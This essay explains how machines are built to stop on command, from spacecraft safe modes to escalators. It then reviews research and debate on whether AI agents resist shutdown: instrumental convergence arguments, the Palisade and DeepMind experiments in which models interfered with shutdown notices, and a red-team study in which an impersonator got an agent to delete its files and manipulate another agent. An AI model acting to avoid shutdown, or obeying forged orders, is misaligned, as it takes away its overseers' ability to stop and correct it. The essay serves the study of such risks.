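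Real safeguards are less reliable than the perfect ones in the example. If a spare battery also fails in 5% of deliveries, independently of the first, both fail in 0.25%. If one battery fault in ten damages both batteries, as a bad charger might, these shared faults alone cause 0.5% of deliveries to fail. A third battery can fail too, and so can the device that switches between them.

JPL's engineers accept this by limiting *F* to a specified list of failures. Morgan explains that their designs assume faults occur one at a time, with no second fault until the response to the first has finished. Any further alarms during that response are treated as symptoms of the first fault. The rules usually don't require protection against design errors, sabotage or operators' mistakes, though engineers may add it where practical.

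A safeguard can also cause a failure. On 20 December 1998, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft ignited its main engine for a 15-minute burn, the first of several meant to put it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. Its software was programmed to stop the burn if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, a sign that the engine was pushing the wrong way. The engine's normal starting jolt exceeded that limit, so the software ended the burn within a fraction of a second.

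The stored commands for an aborted burn should then have made the spacecraft safe, but one was missing, and the spacecraft began to turn out of control. It was out of contact for 27 hours. NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) found that the spacecraft had fired its thrusters thousands of times and lost 29 kilograms of fuel. A second attempt in January succeeded, but NEAR reached Eros 13 months late with almost no spare fuel. The protective software had kept the battery from draining completely, but it may also have prolonged the recovery. Even after more than 128 simulations, the board could not fully explain what happened.

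The board thought the software should have ignored the acceleration readings during the brief jolt, or at least used a higher limit. JPL's engineers did something similar for Cassini by turning off the monitors that the burn did not need. Both remedies leave the spacecraft less able to detect a real fault. NEAR's engineers had some evidence for where to set the limit, because the jolt had also occurred during the engine's only previous firing, in 1997, but nobody had realized it mattered.

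### A stop that works whichever part breaks

The designer can use the same mathematics to protect the stop, by defining success as the machine coming to rest when someone orders it to and looking for a design that achieves this under the worst failure in *F*. The coffee robot, for example, might have a brake that a spring applies and an electric current holds off. A flat battery or a cut wire would then stop the robot. The button would also stop it, even if the software had crashed, because it breaks the circuit directly instead of sending the software a message.

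The drawback is more false stops, since every loose wire now ends a delivery. Suppose a robot has two independent stop circuits, each of which fails to respond to 1% of genuine stop orders and triggers by mistake on 1% of deliveries.

- If either circuit can stop the robot alone, it misses 0.01% of genuine orders but stops needlessly on 1.99% of deliveries.
- If both must agree, the two figures change places.
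- With three circuits and a rule that any two can stop the robot, both figures are about 0.03%.

This kind of voting largely removes the conflict when faults are random and independent. It helps much less against an intruder or a capable agent that can reach all three circuits.

The designer's *F* should include the robot's own precautions. If the robot's planning program counts a stop as a failure and finds a way to guard the switch, that guard is another thing that can prevent the stop from working.

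Persistence can also help operators keep control of a machine, as it did on the Cassini spacecraft. Cassini carried a timer, set to several days, that restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer ran out, the software treated the spacecraft as unable to receive commands, put it into safe mode and waited 15 hours for engineers to make contact. If they could not, it began swapping radio parts and antennas, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of changes so that they could try again. After almost six days it switched to the spare computer and repeated the process. Morgan notes that JPL designs its fault responses to disable themselves eventually, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. This response was the exception. It continued until a command got through, so that engineers could still give the spacecraft orders, including an order to stop.

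### Accidental and malicious stops

Most of Cassini's recorded stops were unplanned, despite careful design. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) lists six times the spacecraft entered safe mode between 1998 and 2010. Two followed operators' mistakes in the stored commands, one followed an over-sensitive setting, and one happened after a misaligned star sensor was switched on. Cosmic rays caused the other two. In 2010, a cosmic ray hit a command sent from Earth, and the main computer handed over to its spare.

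These stops became a bigger problem after Cassini reached Saturn. JPL had allowed two weeks to recover from each one, but the spacecraft now needed three course corrections on every orbit, and a long recovery could take it off its planned route. The engineers kept safe mode but made it quicker to leave. An hour after entering it, the spacecraft would switch to a faster radio link, which let it receive commands at 250 bits a second instead of about 8. When false stops do harm mainly because recovery is slow, designers can often reduce the harm by speeding up recovery, without making a genuine stop any harder.

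An emergency stop can hurt people on an escalator because it is immediate, whereas some escalators slow down gently for a routine stop. Under London's railway byelaws, people can be fined for stopping an escalator except in an emergency, but Perez points out that it may be impossible to find out afterwards who pressed a button that everyone could reach. Washington's transit authority had not publicized its buttons, in order to deter pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

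An attacker may target the stop provision itself. The safety controllers at the Saudi plant where investigators found the Triton malware ran on software, so anyone who could rewrite it could in principle shut the plant down needlessly or prevent a necessary shutdown. Preventing a shutdown is worse, because a disabled safety system can look normal until there is an emergency. Triton was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down, and a plant that automatically restarted after every unexplained stop might have kept running with the malware in place.

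A forged order is easier to send to a language-model agent, since it needs only words. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own computers, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks and try to break them. Ash, the agent that shut itself down for a stranger, had an owner called Chris. A researcher who was not the owner took the display name "Chris" and asked for privileged actions in the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking. Ash detected that the researcher's permanent user number had not changed, and refused.

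The same researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person, and it judged ownership mainly from the name and the tone of the messages. It complied with requests to shut down, delete its memory and settings files, and give someone else administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email and on other services may have no single identifier to check. The case shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it would.

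Orders can also come through another agent. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, stored in an online document that the researcher could keep editing. The researcher later added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. Ash followed this instruction and sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. If agents trust messages from other agents, someone forging orders needs to deceive only one of them.

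A ventilator that obeyed every stop order could kill its patient, and an agent that does so can be switched off by anyone able to send it a message. How much proof a machine should demand depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that an order is genuine, *A* the harm from stopping for a false order, and *B* the harm from ignoring a genuine one. Stopping does less expected harm when

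*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If ignoring a real emergency on an escalator is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the escalator should stop whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. The red button works roughly this way, since it requires no proof. During Cassini's burn, a needless stop was the greater danger, because it could lose the mission and a useful order could hardly arrive in time. For a software agent, *A* is small if the order is to pause and someone can easily restart the agent. Ash's impostor also asked the agent to delete files and hand over control, which are much harder to undo and ought to require much stronger proof.

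This rule is weak because somebody has to estimate *p*. Ash's estimate changed completely when the conversation moved to another channel. An agent that has learned to suspect forgeries may also refuse stop commands from its real owner, in which case its designer has made it resist genuine stops. A check outside the agent, such as a digital signature or a switch in a locked room, doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, but it works only if the people who need to stop the agent can get to the key.

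Willingness to obey doesn't guarantee that a machine will stop, either. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher appealed to guilt over a real privacy mistake to press Ash for larger and larger amends, until it agreed to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it couldn't mute incoming messages or halt its own processing, so it answered whenever someone wrote to it. Its owner eventually told it to stay.

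## How a task alone can give a reason to avoid being switched off

A robot may resist being switched off even if no designer intended it to. At a conference in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro responded to a speaker on military robots by saying that even chess robots could be harmful. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that a chess robot will resist being turned off unless somebody designs it very carefully. His paper for the conference, *The basic AI drives* (2008), described a drive toward self-protection in AI systems. He later shortened the argument to a single sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on.

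*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a robot whose utility function values only chess has a reason to resist being unplugged. Roboticists often cite unplugging as a safeguard when nervous onlookers ask about safety, but a future without power contains no chess, so the robot's utility function gives that future a very low score. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because its utility function gives murder no negative weight.

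In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some things help with a wide range of final goals (goals an agent has for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Continued existence is one of these things, because an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas an agent may do something only because it is useful, as most people do when they fill in a tax return to avoid trouble.

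Russell's version is the broadest. He told an interviewer that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve its own existence, and he called this simple mathematics.

### The coffee robot's calculation

Suppose the coffee robot is in the corridor with a full cup, and a passer-by switches it off on one trip in ten. The robot can walk on and take its chances, or it can first block the switch, at a cost *c* in time and effort. Delivering the coffee is worth *R* and being switched off first is worth 0. The way to solve an MDP like this is to work backwards from the possible endings:

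- **Walk on:** 0.9 × *R* + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*R*
- **Block the switch, then walk on:** *R* − *c*

Blocking is better whenever *c* is less than 0.1*R*, or less than *pR* if the chance of a stop is *p* instead of 10%. In Russell's example, *c* is zero, so the robot disables the passer-by however small the chance of a stop.

The obvious remedy is a penalty *d* for interfering with the switch. Interfering is then worth *R* − *c* − *d*, and the robot does it only if *c* + *d* is less than 0.1*R*. With *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 2, the values are as follows.

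| Worth of the delivery (*R*) | Walk on | Block, no penalty | Block, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 99.5 | 97.5 |

When the delivery is worth 10, the penalty changes the robot's choice from blocking the switch to walking on. At 25 the two options tie, and above 25 the robot blocks the switch despite the penalty.

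*R* can grow even if nobody decides that coffee matters more. If a stop would end this trip and the next twenty, each worth 10, the robot stands to lose more than 200, and a penalty that looked large enough for one cup is far too small. The penalty may also fail just when somebody tries to use the switch, because the chance of a stop, *p*, can rise. A robot that leaves its switch alone on an ordinary trip, when *p* is 10%, may see a hand reaching for the switch and put *p* at 90%. With *R* = 10, blocking the switch then gains 9 and costs 2.5.

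A penalty as large as *R* would always work in this model, because the robot can't lose more than *R* by being stopped. But the designer would have to know *R*, which is difficult if the robot learned its goal in training. The penalty also applies only to what the robot's program classifies as interference. Taking the back stairs to avoid the passer-by has the same effect as blocking the switch, but it looks like an ordinary choice of route. An infinite penalty would miss such cases too, and it would have other problems.

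The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected to Russell that disabling a person was unlikely to be the robot's best plan. A robot that is not all-powerful would risk retaliation, and people might build other robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its switch. Zador was arguing that *c* is large for violence. This is a good reason to doubt that the chess robot would turn to murder, but Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. The robot will look for the way to interfere that has the lowest *c*, so showing that *c* is large for one method doesn't rule out interference by another.

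### A machine that pursues its task whatever happens

The calculation assumes that the robot's only objective is to deliver the coffee. The 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* was largely about whether anyone would build such a machine. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, accepted the logic but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to design superintelligent machines would be foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

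LeCun's first point was that the robot's self-preservation ends with the delivery. This is true in Russell's model, where the robot knows when it has finished. Bostrom had already described an agent that doesn't know when it has finished, whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as it has nothing better to do.

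If the coffee robot is 99.9% sure that the right coffee is on the right desk, a stop now would lose it at most 0.1% of *R*. With a 10% chance of a stop, guarding the switch is worth at most 0.0001*R*, a thousandth of what it was worth in the corridor. Almost any drawback to guarding it would outweigh that. Bostrom includes a similar condition: his agent goes on acquiring resources only if doing so has "no relevant cost". LeCun's point therefore holds in a weaker form for ordinary robots, but it is less reassuring for a very powerful agent that can interfere with almost no drawback.

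A deadline removes most of the remaining doubt about whether a task is finished. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an order to bring milk as soon as possible with an order to bring it in the next ten minutes. After ten minutes, the agent has either succeeded or failed, and further checking can't change the result. The post argues that a repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips a year, also discourages endless checking, because seizing the world's resources to recount this year's paperclips could endanger next year's. That may be right, but a repeating goal also gives the agent a permanent reason to stay on, since it always has next year's paperclips to make.

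LeCun then argued that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that doing so would be like building a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to give a coffee robot the ability to kill people without also making it rank a life above a cup of coffee. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. His examples included social media systems that maximise clicks and companies that maximise profit from fossil fuels. Richard Mallah added that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

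LeCun and Russell then drew opposite conclusions from Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks. LeCun said that the change, made several years earlier, showed that people correct bad objectives. Russell said that the need for it proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both are right about what happened, but nobody in the exchange suggested that Facebook's ranking software had tried to keep its old objective, so the case is weak evidence about a machine that could try to do so. It does show that competent people sometimes leave an important term out of an objective, which LeCun had treated as barely credible.

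LeCun's remaining point was that engineers can update an objective when it goes wrong. He compared this to teaching children and passing laws, but expected it to be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. He suggested that everyone might agree on the need for updates, and that the real dispute was about the risk of building powerful machines whose objectives nobody could modify.

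Bostrom lists keeping one's goals as another convergent aim, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals later if it still has them. Suppose the office switches to tea and an engineer comes to update the robot. No coffee will arrive if the robot is updated or switched off, so its coffee goal gives it the same reason to block the engineer as to block the passer-by.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute this part of the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They hold that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their reason, given in the abstract, concerns timing, in that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to it. For example, if the robot stops wanting to make coffee and wants to make tea instead, it isn't failing to take the means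 to its goal when it makes no coffee.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one reader replied that the agents to worry about are those that want an outcome the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him willing to kill, because he would judge the pill by the values he had before taking it. The coffee robot in the MDP also judges every option by its present utility function, so it would block the update whether or not rationality required it to. The timing objection does matter for agents whose goals work more like a current assignment than a lasting concern. But it doesn't weaken the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off, because switching the robot off doesn't change its goal.

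Yoshua Bengio, summing up both sides, thought they disagreed about whether people can close the gap between what they want and what a machine pursues. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell was not, given what was at stake. Bengio also worried that as systems gain power, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

LeCun's final argument was that almost no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. That has partly changed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes agents in which a language model plans how to reach a goal set by a user, and software carries out the plan and revises it based on the results. But such an agent may still lack a fixed objective like *R*, and LeCun's description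 of training remains a reason not to assume that it has one.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Russell's example shows that a goal can favour interference, but not how many goals do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of how common such goals are. They studied optimal policies, those that collect as much reward as possible, in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with a finite number of states.

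Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hallway that leads to a kitchen and a lobby, and that it can stay in either room forever. The three outcomes, "off", "kitchen" and "lobby", have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the outcome worth 3. "Off" is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four, or two-thirds. With three rooms to stay in instead of two, the share would be three-quarters.

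Staying on is more likely to be the better choice because it leads to more places, and a high reward is more likely to be in one of several places than in a single one. Turner and colleagues prove that when an environment has certain symmetries of this kind, seeking power is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of every reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in one of the original paper's examples. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

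"Power" here means the reward an agent could collect from a state onwards, excluding the reward for the state it is already in, averaged over many reward functions and rescaled. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

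Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the share of them that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a real robot will resist it. Someone who wants a robot to switch itself off at six o'clock can choose one of the minority of reward functions that favour doing so. The theorems also concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend them to the policies that real systems learn.

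*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that training rarely settles what an agent has learned to pursue. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so both goals fitted the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's training its training-compatible goal set, and assume that the agent learns one of them at random.

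They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Suppose the agent has learned a goal that makes shutting down best. Say shutdown is worth 20, and standing at a charging point is worth 1 per step.
2. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can stay at the charging point. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, staying there forever is worth 10. Shutdown wins by 20 to 10.
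3. Swap the two numbers. Shutdown is now worth 1 and the charging point 200, so the agent carries on.
4. Neither state came up in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original and is just as likely.

If the agent could revisit *n* such places, every goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. With nine such places that is at least 90%, but with one it is at least half, which is too low to predict that the agent will avoid shutdown.

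Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, gives enough weight to the distant future, and cannot get from the new situation back to any state it met in training. They also assume that no reward is negative. This last condition excludes some ordinary designs, such as a robot that loses a point for every minute it runs and might therefore shut down early to lose fewer points.

Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. He imagines a person who has learned not to steal coming across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person will walk away, even though nobody taught them about albino snakes. Under the assumption, a goal that favours stealing the snake would be as likely as one that favours leaving it. Thorstad points to evidence that current AI models learn general features such as theft and danger,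 and apply them fairly reliably in new cases. An agent that has learned to respect people's requests may therefore respect a stop request it has never seen before.

This is a strong objection to the 90% figure, but it doesn't show that training will push an agent towards stopping. If an agent has met interruptions only as obstacles, such as closed doors and crashed programs, it may have learned to get past interruptions in general. Thorstad grants that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests and that adding more could improve safety. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that good behaviour is.

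### Agents with random desires, and agents with several

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts Bostrom's starting point but reaches a different result. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If she is perfectly rational and faces a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. So if Sia could either block her off switch or leave it alone, someone who didn't know her desires should think she is no more likely to block it than to leave it alone.

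This argument differs from Turner and colleagues' mainly in what the agent can care about. Their agents get reward only for the states they visit, not for how they reach them. Sia may also care about the act itself. She might prefer a world in which she left the switch alone to an otherwise identical one in which she blocked it, and if her desires are random, the opposite preference is equally likely.

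Gallow also separates what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In the coffee calculation, 0.1*R* is the value of having a safe switch and *c* is the cost of getting one. A common answer is that *c* will be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs already assumes something about the agent's desires.

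He does find some convergence when Sia faces a series of choices. In many simple cases she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected. She also tends towards options that leave her more choices later, but these aren't always the options most likely to keep her alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so with random desires she will probably play.

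That example depends on the safe option being the one that ends her choices. With an off switch, the safe option normally keeps choices open. The robot that goes on down the corridor has many decisions ahead and the robot that is off has none, so Gallow's own result leans towards staying on in the case that matters here. *The Veto Variable* (2026) acknowledges that he doesn't find a general bias towards self-preservation, and uses the convergence literature only as supporting evidence.

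A more direct reply, which Gallow raises but sets aside, is that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than any of the countless other things it might want. This weakens the fear of a machine with alien goals, but it strengthens the coffee calculation, because the designers have chosen a goal that the robot can't achieve while it is off. Most goals chosen this way give a robot some reason to stay on, even if most possible goals don't.

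Tarsney gives the most careful formal defence of the claim that power is useful for most goals, and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. He also starts with random goals, but allows any ranking of final outcomes, so he doesn't need the MDP theorems' assumption that rewards add up over time. He cautions that without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim therefore predicts little in many situations, though it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Staying on and shutting down may be among the easier options to compare, because an agent that stays on can usually switch itself off later. It keeps most of what stopping now would offer and has other options too.

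Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, which the calculation can also include. A coffee robot that also cares about people's wishes loses something by blocking the passer-by. This loss works like the penalty *d*, except that it comes from the robot's own goals and covers the back stairs as well as the switch, provided the robot understands that the passer-by wants to stop it. The robot then interferes only if *pR* is greater than *c* plus what its other goals lose. Nobody can say in general which side is larger, and Russell's claim about "any goal whatsoever" shows only that *pR* is above zero.

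Thorstad adds that a request to stop is information. It suggests that carrying on could go badly, so an agent that cares about the result may want to stop. He concludes that people who expect resistance must defend their assumptions about how much an agent cares about human wishes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends this demand to technical assumptions about how developers build the system. Both demands are fair, and they apply equally to anyone who expects the robot's respect for people to outweigh every task it will ever have, including one worth a hundred times as much as a coffee.

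### Which agents and tasks the argument covers

The strength of the reason depends on how much the agent would lose by being stopped. The table shows the most that would be worth giving up to guard the switch against a 10% chance of a stop, if the robot cares only about the task.

| The robot's task and situation | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| One coffee, still in the corridor | 0.1*R* |
| The same, but another robot completes 95% of interrupted deliveries | 0.005*R* |
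| One coffee, delivered, and the robot is 99.9% sure of it | 0.0001*R* |
| Coffee by ten o'clock, and it is now past ten | 0 |
| Coffee every day from now on | A tenth of the value of all future deliveries |

Bostrom notes that a software agent that can easily make exact copies of itself may not need to preserve any particular one. Such an agent might let an operator close one copy without resisting. It would have a reason to resist only if the operator tried to stop the whole job, so a test that closes a single copy could wrongly suggest that the agent accepts being switched off.

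The argument requires the agent to be a planner that knows about the switch, can affect it, and compares outcomes by how well they serve its goal. MuZero, the game-playing program, doesn't meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to define than it looks. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the coffee MDP the definition is exact, since an act promotes the goal if it raises expected utility. It is much less clear what would count as promoting a goal for a language model following a written instruction.

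The argument therefore applies best to a capable planner that has a valuable, open-ended task nobody else will finish and gives little weight to anything else. It barely applies to a robot with one errand, a deadline and a replacement available. Most language-model agents fall in between. Their tasks are usually short and somebody can restart them. But they can plan, they can often read about their own shutdown in the files they work on, and nobody can look up how much weight they give to finishing.

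## What AI agents do when a stop order interrupts their work

To test how strongly language-model agents are inclined to finish their tasks, researchers have interrupted them during maths problems, software repairs and invented office crises. The results range from perfect obedience to resistance in nearly every trial, and most of the debate is about why they vary.

### How training could teach an agent to work past a stop

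Like the coffee robot that its designers rewarded for every delivery, a language-model agent could learn a habit of carrying on. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 when its repaired program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. It could learn to work past stop orders like this:

1. During training, some commands fail, some files turn out to be locked and some downloads time out.
2. If the agent gives up, it scores 0. If it finds another way and the program passes, it scores 1.
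3. The training strengthens a habit of treating any message that blocks the work as a problem to solve.
4. No stop order ever appears in training, or one does and stopping scores 0 like any other unfinished attempt.
5. In use, a stop order reaches the agent as text, sometimes in the same place as its error messages, and the agent treats it like one.

It is well documented that developers reward models for completing tasks. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's 2025 investigation of shutdown resistance, called it unsurprising that models are goal-directed, given how developers train them. Another suggested that training sometimes rewards completing a task over obeying. It is still conjecture that the habit carries over from locked files to stop orders. The main experiments on stop orders used finished models, so they can't show which part of the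 training produced the behaviour.

Instructions can create the same pressure without any special training. An agent told to keep going until the tests pass has a reason to treat an early stop as a failure. The effect of instructions is easier to study than that of training, because a researcher can change the wording and rerun the experiment.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The work comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Each model had to solve simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later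 problems, since this meant it had interfered with the shutdown.

According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the instructions didn't mention it. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

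The researchers then told the models, in the user's message, to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2% of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over all others.

The position of the instruction also mattered. A developer can put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction there than in the user's message. This may be because the user's message also contained the task, so an instruction beside it was harder to overlook, but this is a guess. The finding matters because companies would normally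 use the system prompt for a rule that applies to all of an agent's work. In trials where models were explicitly told not to interfere, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

A one-week replication project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, supports the basic result. With the instruction in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 trials, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 trials in the original study. Because the replication's sample was small, chance could explain much of the gap.

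### Survival, the task or an unclear instruction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The user had told them to solve all the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. The team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
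|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

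OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Compliance in all of 1,000 runs makes a resistance rate above about 0.3% unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The 7% in the first row isn't comparable with Palisade's figures because the DeepMind team used a stricter measure. It counted a model as failing if it looked around briefly before accepting the shutdown, which Palisade counted as a pass.

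The last row of the table is the best evidence against a drive to survive, because a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would still want to after handing in its answers. The row doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, since by then a model that cared only about the task would have nothing left to protect, and a model confused about priorities would no longer face a conflict.

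Clearer instructions don't quite settle why some models resist shutdown. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that a model can work out that avoiding shutdown helps its task and still obey, because it gives more weight to a clear order than to that reasoning. One of the investigators disagreed, and no longer thought the experiment offered much evidence of general self-preservation. The investigator thought the results fitted the simpler explanation, that a model resists because a shutdown would end its present task, though they didn't rule out that training had left it with a general tendency to preserve itself.

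They also disagreed about how reassuring the results were. The investigator thought that if people can set a model's goals in plain language and tell it which limits override them, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid. The reader replied that avoiding shutdown is only one of many unwanted behaviors that help a model complete a task, and that nobody can write an instruction against each of them. All the results in the table are consistent with both views.

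Readers also disputed whether the original instructions were unclear. One compared the experiment to a maths quiz in which the examiner tells people to let anyone who comes for their pen take it. Few people would then hide the pen. A member of the team answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the warning is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. Among the runs where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, 89% included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% without the warning.

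The DeepMind test has a weakness because the successful instructions changed two things at once. They ranked shutdown above the task and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. The team had added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from unclear instructions about how to comply, rather than from a drive to survive or an attachment to the task.

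Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions of its own and found that some resistance remained. According to CleanTechnica (2025), it concluded that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wordings in its own version of the experiment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. BlueDot's replication used wording modelled on DeepMind's and saw no resistance from o4-mini in 100 trials. None of these groups reported trying this wording on Grok 4, the model that had resisted most.

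CleanTechnica also reported Palisade's finding that models were far more likely to disobey when told "you will never run again". This looks like evidence for a survival drive. Gemini's calm acceptance of being replaced seems to conflict with it, but Gemini was told of its replacement only alongside an instruction that shutdown took priority. A weak preference for staying on might affect behaviour only when the instructions leave room for it. Google DeepMind says that both sets of results are compatible with such a preference.

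The two groups are closer than the exchange suggests. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a true survival drive in *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The DeepMind team considers the behaviour an accident risk, in which a model causes harm that neither it nor the user intended. For an operator whose agent has just worked past a shutdown, the difference may matter mainly when choosing a remedy.

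Some behaviour is harder to explain as attachment to the task. In University of California research described by Fortune (2026), models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human writing about protecting others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

All of these experiments gave the model its goal in the prompt. A goal learned in training might persist even when someone rewrites the instructions. One reader suggested training a goal into a model and then introducing a shutdown that conflicts with it, and a member of the DeepMind team expected stronger resistance in such a test.

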